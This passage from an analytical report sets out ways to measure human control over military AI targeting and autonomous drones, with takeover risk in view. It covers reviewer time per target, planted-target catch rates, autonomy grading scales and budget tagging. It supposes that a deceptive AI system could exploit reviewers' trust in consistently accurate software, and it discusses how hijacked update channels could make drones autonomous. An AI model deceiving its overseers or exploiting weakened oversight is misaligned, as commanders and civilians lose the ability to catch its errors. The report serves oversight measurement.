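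The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it. About half the advice was correct, so 45 per cent of all trials would be about 90 per cent of the trials with correct advice, yet the cadets had correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft on their own. By its own account, the study cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

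This is fairly encouraging about trained people, but the cadets were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit. Nobody has shown that they would do as well in the tenth hour of a shift. The experiment also could not test errors of omission.

Evidence of automation bias in civilian work is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data corrected the AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job.

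Better software may make the problem worse. Earlier research cited in the West Point study found that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers who have seen many correct targets have little reason to check the next one closely. A deceptive AI system could exploit this, but none of these experiments tested advice from such a system.

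People can keep control of a function even when a machine performs part of it. Kahn notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer handles the launch more safely. The pilot still decides to take off. Coding every subtask by whether a person or a machine performs it would record a loss of human control here, even though no important control was lost.

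### Time per target

A measure of real control can start with how long a person has for each decision, and the best public figures are for Maven. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) reports an official's estimate that the US military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision and 1,000 with it. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, to Maven reportedly raised the number to 5,000. CSIS's source for that fivefold gain is an anonymous official quoted in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, so the evidence for it is weak.

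Neither source gives the number of reviewers. Assume that there are 50, each working ten hours a day, which makes 30,000 minutes of review.

| Targets processed a day | Minutes per target with 50 reviewers | Minutes per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 6 | 2.4 |

Keeping 300 minutes per target at the highest rate would take 2,500 reviewers. The US Army has shown more interest in making decisions faster than in adding reviewers. MeriTalk quotes the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the Maven programme, describing an Army vision of units making a thousand good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. At that rate, fifty reviewers would have three minutes for each decision.

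However, the fall from 300 minutes to six overstates how much thinking time was lost. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that staff used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that rate, they spent about nine of the 300 minutes on analysis. If the software removed all the gathering, reviewers would have 30 minutes to think about each target at 1,000 targets a day and six at 5,000. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, but they suggest that the first jump in speed could have improved human review, while the second may have begun to weaken it.

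Also, not every processed target is struck. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war in Iran, according to Steckler, or about 340 a day. At that rate, the same 50 reviewers would have had 88 minutes per target. On the first day, when CSIS counts more than 1,000 strikes, they would have had at most 30 minutes per strike.

The 5,000 figure is what the system could process, and it may have processed far fewer candidates on a given day. Targets also go unstruck because there are too few aircraft or bombs, or because commanders prefer to watch them. Dividing 340 by 5,000 therefore doesn't show that people rejected 93 per cent of the candidates. The number of candidates that reviewers saw hasn't been published, so on these staffing assumptions the time per target in Iran could have been anywhere from six minutes to an hour and a half.

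The number of people doing the work may matter more than the minutes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Breaking Defense (2025) puts the old cell at 2,000 people and the new one at 20, though an exercise is easier than a war and the older figure includes support staff. Both cells have a human in the loop, but if each person independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing or blocking an unlawful operation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 86 per cent with 2,000 people and 2 per cent with 20.

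Counting users would give the opposite impression, because the number rises as the military relies more on the software. Maven had just over 20,000 users in 2025, and *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports more than 100,000 by September 2026. Most of them presumably never review a target.

### Rejections and the power to stop

Wilson and colleagues propose asking people who work with AI how often they override it and how often they go along with it. The rejection rate is a natural second measure, but a low rate is ambiguous because reviewers who approve 99 per cent of targets may either have excellent software or have stopped checking the targets.

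Testers can tell these apart by planting false targets during exercises. If they hide 50 among 5,000 candidates and the reviewers reject 30, the catch rate is 60 per cent, plus or minus about 14 points. If the software were wrong 10 per cent of the time, as +972 reported of Lavender, those reviewers would let through about 200 bad targets a day. The West Point result suggests that reviewers should also record their own judgement on a sample of cases before seeing the machine's, so that testers can distinguish agreement from obedience.

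For takeover risk, the test should check whether reviewers ask what a strike is for, as well as whether they catch mistakes. Software helping to seize a capital might correctly identify the parliament building, so some of the planted targets should be accurately labeled but plainly unlawful to attack.

Reviewers can also reject only what the software shows them. Annett and Giordano (2026) warn in *Losing the Loop* that when AI systems rank and filter information, a person keeps the authority to decide but chooses from options the machine has already narrowed. Periodically checking the detections that the software discarded would show how much the software decides before a person sees the results.

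The remaining measure is whether people can stop an action after approving it. Testers can order aborts at random in exercises and record how many succeed, whether they still work with communications jammed, and how long they take compared with the weapon's time to reach its target.

Human intervention does not always improve the outcome. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that they had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft. A force could reasonably automate a task because people do it badly, but the indicator should still record the loss of human leverage.

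### A five-part score for human control

Such measures could be combined into one number. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, October 2026) presents a score for "meaningful human control" that rates a system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions. The score was designed for state cyber weapons, but the dimensions would also fit a drone or a targeting cell.

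| Dimension | What earns a high rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | The operator has documented how the system behaves across its intended uses | 0.25 |
| Predict | The operator can list the possible targets in advance | 0.25 |
| Override | A designated person can abort at any moment | 0.30 |
| Time | Hours pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible | 0.10 |
| Audit | An outside body can review a log of every action | 0.10 |

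An operation's score is the weighted sum of its five ratings. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that kept access to American infrastructure for at least five years, has ratings of 0.70, 0.65, 0.61, 0.70 and 0.70, which give a score of 0.66. That is the highest of the eleven real operations scored, and the lowest is 0.19. The pass mark is 0.875 where the most civilian-looking target has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian, and 0.98 where the targets are wholly civilian.

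Nayak and colleagues found no published expert weights for these five dimensions. They gave Override the most weight because European law and Red Cross guidance both stress the ability to abort, but they call their weights illustrative. Their main finding does not depend on the weights, since all eleven operations fall short on each dimension.

The paper acknowledges that the total can hide a serious weakness. A system with perfect ratings elsewhere and 0.60 on Override scores 0.88 and passes, although the pass mark assumes an Override rating of 0.93. The paper therefore recommends checking each dimension as well as the total. The only system that passed was a hypothetical defensive one, at 0.91. Three copies of a language model rated the same system independently from the same instructions and gave it between 0.80 and 0.82, a fail. The copies agreed closely, so the instructions seem clear,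 but this is weaker evidence than agreement among three experts would be.

The score has a larger gap for targeting, where no dimension measures how long a reviewer looks at a target or how many planted errors the reviewer catches. Its Time dimension covers the interval in which somebody could reverse an action. Maven's time per target could fall from 300 minutes to six without changing the score.

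The five dimensions therefore work better as a checklist that also includes time per decision and catch rate, and sets a minimum for each item. A function that fails any minimum would lose its "in the loop" code. Suppose the invented army requires a 90 per cent catch rate and its targeting staff achieve 60, while every other function passes. Its equal-weight fraction falls from 64 per cent to 55, and its crisis-weighted fraction from 90 to 70. Publishing the nominal and effective figures side by side would show when a force has kept its human reviewers but they are losing control.

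## Grading how autonomous fielded weapons are

A count of functions puts a rifle and a homing missile in the same row, "Engage". Grading each weapon separately can reveal changes within that row years before the row's code changes. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no universally accepted definition, standard or benchmark for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Analysts use several partial scales, which measure different things.

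### The Pentagon's three categories

American officials sort weapons by the glossary of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023):

- Semi-autonomous: the weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track candidates, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer itself in.
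- Autonomous: once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator.
- Operator-supervised autonomous: an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, so an analyst who added the two counts together would count them twice.

The core definition has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the newer text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person. A series of grades begun in 2012 could therefore continue unbroken through 2023, though the review of the directive that the White House ordered in 2026 may interrupt it.

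The definitions classify a weapon as autonomous based on what it can do, but as semi-autonomous based on what it is intended to do. A drone that can pick its own targets, but whose operators always pick for it, arguably meets both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* resolves this overlap by calling a weapon fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select and engage targets by itself.

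A single autonomy grade works for deciding which rules apply to a weapon, but it leaves out information that matters for takeover risk. Someone who hijacked a drone's software could change its authorised mode in minutes but could not give it a sensor it lacks. Analysts should therefore record capability and authorised mode separately, because capability limits what a hijacker would gain and the authorised mode determines how many people currently have to agree before the weapon fires.

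The directive also leaves out mines, cyber weapons and unarmed vehicles, so a count based on it will be lower than one based on the Red Cross definition, which includes mines. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile's sensor will detect only the selected targets, so their grade depends partly on how carefully the crew fires them.

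### Levels, stages and settings

The best-known numerical scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles. The scale's ten levels describe how a person and a computer can share a decision. Most people now use the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
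|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to |
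| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

Levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to a human in the loop, level 6 to a human on the loop, and levels 7 to 10 to a human out of the loop. The steps between levels are very unequal. Moving from 5 to 6 means that an operator who does nothing has in effect approved the action, whereas moving from 8 to 9 only changes what the operator is told afterwards.

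Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also split a task into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. Suppose that drone A gathers and analyses images at level 10, leaves the choice of target to its pilot at level 1 and makes its final dive at level 7. Drone B gathers and analyses images at level 4, with people doing much of the work, then chooses and attacks at level 10. Both drones average 7, so the average hides the most important difference, which is that only drone B chooses its own targets.

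None of these scales measures how hard the job is. A robot lawnmower can work all summer without help, but that doesn't make it more capable than a piloted fighter. NIST, the US standards institute, began workshops in 2003 that led to its *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007). The framework grades an uncrewed system on three axes: the complexity of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. The working group first called its central idea "levels of autonomy" and later renamed it "contextual autonomous capability".

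The extra axes help explain why some weapons became autonomous so early. Israel's Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radar by itself in the early 1990s, scores high on independence, but its mission is fairly simple because a working radar gives away its position by transmitting. A drone searching a village for a camouflaged truck has a harder mission in a harder environment, and it may need a pilot even if its software is far better than Harpy's.

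In the newest proposal, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) reject the idea of a single definition. They argue that the American and Red Cross definitions cover too much. Landmines, missile interceptors and radar-seeking missiles qualify, and arguably so does a chatbot that picks people online and posts propaganda tailored to them. Stricter definitions can cover too little. Britain's defence ministry used to reserve "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons.

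Lundgren and Wood instead offer a template that describes a weapon as having autonomy of level n in functions x, y and z. The functions can be the steps of an attack, from finding a target to assessing the damage. They do not prescribe a set of levels, so an analyst has to supply one and can use the ten-level scale. An entry might read "level 7 in finding and tracking, level 5 in engaging".

The template also has optional slots, including one for whether the designers built the weapon to attack people or objects. Any takeover dataset should include this slot. Harpy, for example, gets one of the highest grades for autonomy, but it homes in on radar transmitters, so it would be useless for controlling a crowd.

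### Six weapons on two scales

The weapons in the table below are all drones that fly into their targets, and some versions can also carry out other parts of a mission. The grades are judgements based mainly on the descriptions in Just Security. They use the ten-level scale and apply only to the choice of target. "7+" means that nobody approves the choice or gets time to veto it. It doesn't specify an exact level because public accounts rarely reveal what a drone reports back.

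| Weapon | Pentagon category by capability | Pentagon category by reported mode | Level by capability | Level by reported mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | Autonomous | Autonomous | 7+ | 7+ |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Disputed | Disputed | 1 or 7+ | 1 or 7+ |
| V2U (Russia) | Autonomous | Unknown | 7+ | Unknown |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions (US) | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | 1 | 1 |
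| Altius 600 and 700 (US) | Operator-supervised autonomous | Semi-autonomous | 6 | 5 |
| Operation Spiderweb drones (Ukraine) | Disputed | Semi-autonomous | 3 or 7+ | 3 |

Between three and five of the six weapons are autonomous if graded by capability, and between one and three if graded by reported mode, so the count depends a lot on which column is used. The proportions can't be applied to whole arsenals, because these weapons were listed for being disputed.

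The Kargu-2 drone has caused the most argument. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described its possible use in Libya's civil war against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it was fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the entire precision strike. The missing link doesn't settle the question, because a drone that keeps chasing a target its pilot chose before the signal dropped is semi-autonomous, but from the ground it would look the same as one that found the target by itself. A grader would need to know when somebody chose the target, which the public accounts don't establish.

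Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. According to Ukrainian intelligence, it can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. Ukraine has a stake in how the weapon is portrayed, but it can also examine the wreckage, which can reveal a good deal about the drone's capabilities, though very little about what orders the Russian crews had.

The gap between capability and mode is clearest in Altius, a drone made by Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", able to intervene while the drone carries out the entire mission. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort once the drone has identified a possible target. Altius is therefore used at level 5 but marketed as capable of level 6. The only evidence for level 5 is that interview with the seller, which is now three years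 old.

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used small quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final target groups, but the drones could identify and rank targets with onboard software and adjust their course after losing the signal. If a pilot marks a row of parked bombers and the drone dives on one of them after losing contact, graders will disagree about whether the pilot or the drone selected the target. The directive supports saying that the pilot did, provided the row counts as a specific target group. Which bomber the drone hit hardly matters for takeover risk, because the attack would not have happened without the pilot.

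Graders would mostly agree about Switchblade 600 if they were grading the same function. In earlier versions, people piloted the drone and gave up control only for the final dive, during which it could follow its target without a data link. The choice of target gets level 1, and the dive gets level 7 or higher. Harpy is less clear-cut because a crew may launch it at an area where they know of one particular radar battery. A grader could call that battery a specific target group and mark Harpy as semi-autonomous in that use.

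### Why grades shift

Under the Pentagon's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a "specific target group", but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. An example in Just Security raises the question of what happens when the formation breaks up. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives.

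If a tank drove at 30 kilometres an hour, it could travel 10 kilometres in those 20 minutes, so the search area would cover more than 300 square kilometres. If there were other tanks in that area, the swarm would probably be searching for tanks in general, which the glossary doesn't allow, but the commander could still claim that he had chosen the targets. Graders can reduce this ambiguity by setting limits beforehand on the time and distance between a person's choice and the strike. A weapon that exceeds either limit would count as autonomous, regardless of how its operators describe it.

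Software updates cause a different problem. Suppose an army has 1,000 drones that need an operator's approval for every attack. If weapons are graded by operating mode, the army has no autonomous weapons. If an update instead gives the operator ten seconds to veto each attack, the army has 1,000 the next morning, and nothing would show up in procurement budgets or satellite photographs. A dataset that recorded capability would have listed all 1,000 from the start.

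American rules would slow such a change. Under the Department of Defense directive, testers must check changed software, and senior officials must approve most weapons that gain an autonomous mode. Exceptions include some supervised defensive systems. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets differ "substantially" from those approved. But what counts as substantial is a matter of judgment, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. These rules would not stop an intruder who had taken over the channel for sending updates.

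One test that works across all these scales is to cut a drone's radio link during an exercise and see what it does. The drone is autonomous if it looks for a new target, but not if it aborts or continues towards the target its operator chose. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required designers to prevent uncrewed semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 version omits this explicit requirement, although a weapon intended to choose new targets would not fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

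Manufacturers' descriptions of their own weapons are poor evidence of how autonomous those weapons are. According to Just Security, contractors can be expected to use whatever terms win contracts, which often means overstating autonomy. STM had an incentive to understate it after its drone appeared in a UN report as a possible killer robot. Statements against a company's interest deserve more weight. For example, in January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes autonomy systems for drones, described the state of swarming as "overstated", according to Steckler.

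### Drones per operator

Counting drones per operator avoids many of these disputes. The analyst divides the number of armed drones in action at a given moment by the number of people controlling them, including anyone who approves targets. Mechanics and drivers count toward the measures of maintenance and supply instead.

For most drones in Ukraine, the ratio of drones to pilots is still one or lower. Steckler reports that, as of August 2026, every uncrewed system needed at least one pilot and many needed a crew. Swarms could raise the ratio by letting one pilot oversee several drones, but swarms are still immature and vulnerable to jamming.

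The table shows what a rise would mean for an assumed force with 6,000 drones in action, each finding one possible target every ten minutes.

| Drones per operator | Operators on duty | Operator time per possible target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12,000 | 20 minutes |
| 1 | 6,000 | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 1 minute |
| 100 | 60 | 6 seconds |

At 100 drones per operator, 60 people would have to go along with an unlawful order, the same number as the troops who deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967. (Mechanics could still refuse to service the drones, but that would take longer to have an effect.) The last column also helps check official claims. If a ministry reported 100 drones per operator and claimed that a person carefully reviewed every target, either its drones were finding very few targets or the review was a formality.

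Hepworth and colleagues describe how people move from control towards command as the ratio of robots to people rises and the robots take on more complex tasks. A commander states the purpose and limits, and the machines work out the rest. They favour this approach for highly autonomous forces, and argue that the usual idea of "meaningful human control" assumes robots with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They may be right about military effectiveness, but such a commander has fewer chances to notice a problem than a pilot who watches the target through a camera. For takeover risk, a rising ratio should therefore count as a loss of human leverage.

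A unit can inflate its ratio of drones to operators by counting drones that are parked or circling, so the best time to measure is the busiest hour of an operation. If pilots work in three shifts, the force depends on three times as many people as a snapshot shows. The ratio is meaningless for weapons like Harpy, which have no operator choosing targets after launch, so they need a separate count of launches per crew. The ratio also doesn't distinguish an operator who approves each attack from one who can only veto it, so it works best alongside a record of which mode is authorised.

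### Small drones in late 2026

Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed systems a year, most of them first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Steckler found that many now include some AI but most are only as effective as their pilots. The software can recognise and classify targets, keep a drone on course for a chosen target after the signal drops, and navigate without GPS. American weapons and aircraft have used versions of all three for decades, but the price and scale are new. The Fourth Law supplies a guidance module for about $300 per drone.

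A March 2025 CSIS report, cited by Steckler, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. That reduced the number of drones an army had to send for each arrival from between five and ten to fewer than one and a half. If a basic drone costs $500 (an assumption), the $300 module cuts the cost per arrival from $2,500–5,000 to about $1,000–1,150. A drone that arrives can still miss, and the precision of these strikes remained low. The figures are also more than a year and a half old and may be outdated, because this war changes quickly.

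This improvement would not raise a drone's grade on any scale of target choice, because the pilot still picks the target. But it lets each pilot do several times as much damage. An analyst who tracked only grades would miss a substantial fall in the human labour needed for each successful attack.

Onboard computers seriously limit how autonomous a weapon can be. The best object-detection models that run on small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. For example, if the laboratory version found 90 of 100 vehicles in a test, the drone's version would find about 63. Models that can reason about a scene, and might tell a working tank from a wrecked one, take far longer than combat allows. Cheap expendable drones can't carry the extra computing power that larger aircraft can. Graders should therefore assess the version that flies, because a laboratory demonstration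 will overstate its capability.

Battlefield conditions impose other limits. Cameras used for navigation struggle in poor visibility, and low-flying drones have no equivalent of the satellite imagery that high-flying aircraft use to find their way. Both armies put out inflatable and plywood decoys. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes or disguising themselves as trees. Training data is also scarce. Nobody has a record of the next battlefield comparable to Waymo's more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate, and Waymo still employs remote staff to help its cars out of difficult situations.

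Heavier jamming is only weak evidence that autonomy is about to spread. It gives armies a strong reason to automate, since jamming doesn't stop a drone that needs no signal, but they can also use fibre-optic cable. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a cable back to the pilot, which defeats radio jamming and keeps a person in control.

Steckler's finding that every system still needs a pilot seems to conflict with the Ukrainian account of V2U. Both could be true if V2U usually flies with more human direction than it needs. Otherwise, V2U is an important exception, because it would show that a small drone can already do the whole job in combat without a pilot, even if badly.

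Steckler thinks sustained research could remove many of the technical limits. Small onboard computers are improving, and investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson processors in both Russian and Ukrainian drones. The 30 per cent gap is a convenient indicator of this progress because anyone with a current drone processor and a standard set of test images can remeasure it each year.

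## Reading budgets and procurement records for the uncrewed share of the force

A weapon's grade describes what it can do. Budgets and procurement records help show how many an armed force owns, and the American ones are unusually detailed and mostly public. They separate crewed from uncrewed systems fairly well, but hardly ever separate remotely piloted drones from autonomous ones. An analyst can use them to estimate how much of a force is uncrewed, and then has to work out how much of that share still depends on pilots.

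### The budget documents

The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal year 2027 (FY2027) began in October 2026. The Pentagon published the line-by-line details of its request for that year in April. Four sets of documents matter most:

- The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) lists the equipment the Pentagon wants to buy, with quantities and costs.
- The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists research, development and testing programmes, without quantities.
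- The Weapons book, formally *Program Acquisition Cost by Weapon System*, combines both kinds of money for major programmes.
- The justification books, which each service publishes, break a line down into unit costs, contractors, contract dates and planned deliveries.

The unit cost should come from the justification books, because dividing a programme's total by its quantity can be very misleading. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists $1.75 billion and three aircraft for the Navy's MQ-25 refuelling drone. That works out at $583 million each, but the total also covers development and spare parts.

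The Congressional Research Service warns that its figures may leave out the cost of housing, sustaining and operating weapons. Operators' pay is in a separate personnel budget, so a drone programme can appear to need no people.

### Tagging the uncrewed lines

Searching for "unmanned" and "uncrewed" is a reasonable start, but it can miss the many lines that use abbreviations such as UAS and UxS, or only a product name. Names also vary between documents. The Pentagon calls its main drone office the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* uses "Working Group" instead of "Warfare Group".

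Some funding for uncrewed systems sits under budget headings that don't mention them. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $34.6 million for "Unmanned System Common Development" under the defence industrial base, and $50 million for an uncrewed ship under maritime superiority. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to add money for uncrewed ground vehicles to the budget line for the XM30, the Army's new infantry combat vehicle. An analyst who classified whole programmes as crewed or uncrewed would count that added money as crewed spending.

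Overcounting spending on uncrewed systems is a bigger mistake than undercounting it. The Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion in FY2027 for Drone Dominance, its initiative to buy cheap drones in very large numbers, but less than a third of that would buy uncrewed systems.

| Part of the Drone Dominance request | Billions of dollars | What it would pay for | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | 16.85 | Uncrewed systems for air, land, sea and underwater | Uncrewed |
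| Counter-drone | 14.40 | Defences for more than 250 sites | Counter-drone |
| Contested logistics | 13.53 | Leased sites, container platforms and commercial transport | Support |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | Software that lets uncrewed systems work together | Autonomy |
| Force generation | 4.32 | Training, exercises and support for operators and commanders | People |

The uncrewed share depends heavily on how budget lines are tagged. The Congressional Research Service's selected aircraft programmes total $73.6 billion, of which the five uncrewed lines account for $5.8 billion, or 8 per cent. Adding the Drone Dominance purchases to both figures raises the uncrewed share to 25 per cent, and adding the whole initiative raises it to 47 per cent. The 47 per cent figure is wrong because it counts weapons for shooting drones down. The 25 per cent figure is somewhat too high as a share of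 aircraft because some of the purchases would be boats and ground vehicles.

Every dataset also needs an "unidentified" tag for funding that cannot be fully traced. The Congressional Research Service could not fully match a $13.5 billion request for hypersonic defences to budget lines, even with extra Pentagon data on some programmes. Classified lines add to the uncertainty.

### Comparing FY2026 with FY2027

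The most quoted figure is the increase of about 24,000 per cent for DAWG, from $225.9 million in FY2026 to a requested $54.6 billion. Much of the increase seems to come from a change in accounting. The FY2026 figure covered one small office, but a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new request "consolidates" all uncrewed efforts, including procurement, training and sustainment.

A fairer comparison uses the totals in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). For FY2026 the Pentagon sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons, a total of $16.5 billion. For FY2027 it sought the $53.6 billion plus $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as the collaborative combat aircraft, a drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The FY2027 total is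 $74.6 billion, about four and a half times as much.

Even this comparison is rough, because the $21 billion includes munitions that may be unrelated to drones. The Department of War also describes the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year investment", so dividing it by one year's spending probably exaggerates the growth.

The P-1 also leaves out drones bought with research and development funds, so an analyst who relied on its quantities would miss them. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the Pentagon requested DAWG's money as this type of funding. It can pay for finished weapons, though Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told reporters that the military typically doesn't use it to buy a large lot of one thing.

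### From request to delivery

A budget request is only a proposal. Congress then passes an authorisation act, which sets policy and recommends amounts, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. The annual defence authorisation provides no funding itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). After an appropriation, the Pentagon signs contracts that commit, or "obligate", the money, and the contractor delivers some time later. A useful dataset has a separate column for each stage and never combines amounts from different stages into one total.

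The administration put $53.6 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion FY2027 drone request into a separate $350 billion package. It hoped to pass the package through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in each chamber. By August, none of the defence committees' bills covered the package, so they left out most of the drone money, and several Republican lawmakers doubted that the package had the votes, according to *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026). Republicans were working on a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions and meet other needs arising from the war in Iran.

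Three committees kept the remaining $1 billion for DAWG in their regular bills. In November the Senate's appropriators proposed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If this is added to the $1 billion, DAWG would get about $4 billion. That would be 7 per cent of the request but almost 18 times what it received in FY2026, so a journalist could accurately describe it as either a steep cut or a large increase.

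As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a full-year defence appropriation. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* explains that the military cannot use this money to start new production or raise production above FY2026 rates. Flat drone orders this autumn are therefore weak evidence about what the Pentagon wants.

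Appropriated money can also sit unspent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed. That law provided about $152 billion for national defence. The money is also hard to trace because Congress left out the usual statement linking each provision to a budget line.

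Budget requests can also miss purchases of cheap drones. Under the Senate Appropriations Committee's FY2026 rules, the Pentagon generally needs approval from the congressional committees to move money from one purpose to another, known as reprogramming, only when the amount exceeds $15 million. At $2,000 each, that would buy 7,500 drones. The purchase would appear later in reports on transferred funds but never in a budget request.

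The Pentagon announces contracts daily, and the government's spending database, USAspending.gov, also records them. Analysts should count the orders placed under a contract and ignore its ceiling, which is the most the government could spend. Deliveries are the hardest stage to observe, because the schedules in the justification books show only what is planned. Audits, photographs of units with their equipment, and officials' answers to Congress can show whether the weapons arrived.

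### Replicator's shortfall

Replicator shows why the delivery column matters. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline, it had received hundreds. If "thousands" meant at least 2,000 and "hundreds" meant fewer than 1,000, an analyst who had used the promise to forecast the 2025 inventory would have overestimated it by more than a factor of two, and possibly by far more.

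DAWG has since absorbed Replicator, so later deliveries of the same drones may appear under DAWG's name. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered another change in July 2026, creating a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems, known as DRPM-UxS. Putting these programmes under one official could eventually make them easier to follow. In the meantime, each reorganisation risks a break in the series, so an analyst should retag at least two earlier years under the new structure before reporting any growth. More changes may follow, since a Senate committee has proposed a separate robot-warfare command under a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

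Drone Dominance is now where Replicator was in 2023: it has announced a large ambition, but most of the money is not yet in place. Its budget request does include money for logistics and operators as well as drones, which should help. Still, Replicator's record alone is a weak basis for predicting how Drone Dominance will turn out. It is safest to leave the delivery column at zero until there is evidence that drones have reached units.

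### What to divide by

Even with clean data, the uncrewed share depends on the denominator. Consider a hypothetical air force with 1,000 crewed aircraft worth $80 million each and 50,000 drones worth $2,000 each. In a month of war, its crewed aircraft fly 15,000 sorties and hit 12,000 targets, while 30,000 of its drones fly one-way missions and hit 6,000 targets.

| Measure | Crewed | Uncrewed | Uncrewed share |
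|---|---|---|---|
| Number held at the start | 1,000 | 50,000 | 98% |
| Value at the start | $80 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Sorties in the month | 15,000 | 30,000 | 67% |
| Targets hit in the month | 12,000 | 6,000 | 33% |

A minister could call this force almost entirely uncrewed or almost entirely crewed, and be right both times.

The uncrewed share by count barely responds to events. By the end of the month the air force has used up three-fifths of its drones, but the share has fallen only from 98 to 95 per cent (assuming it lost no crewed aircraft). Share by value understates drones instead, since at these prices the air force would need 40 million of them to make up half the value of its inventory. Value works better for new purchases than for the whole inventory. If the air force buys 20 crewed aircraft and 100,000 drones a year, drones make up 11 per cent of its spending on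 new aircraft, and changes in its priorities will show up quickly.

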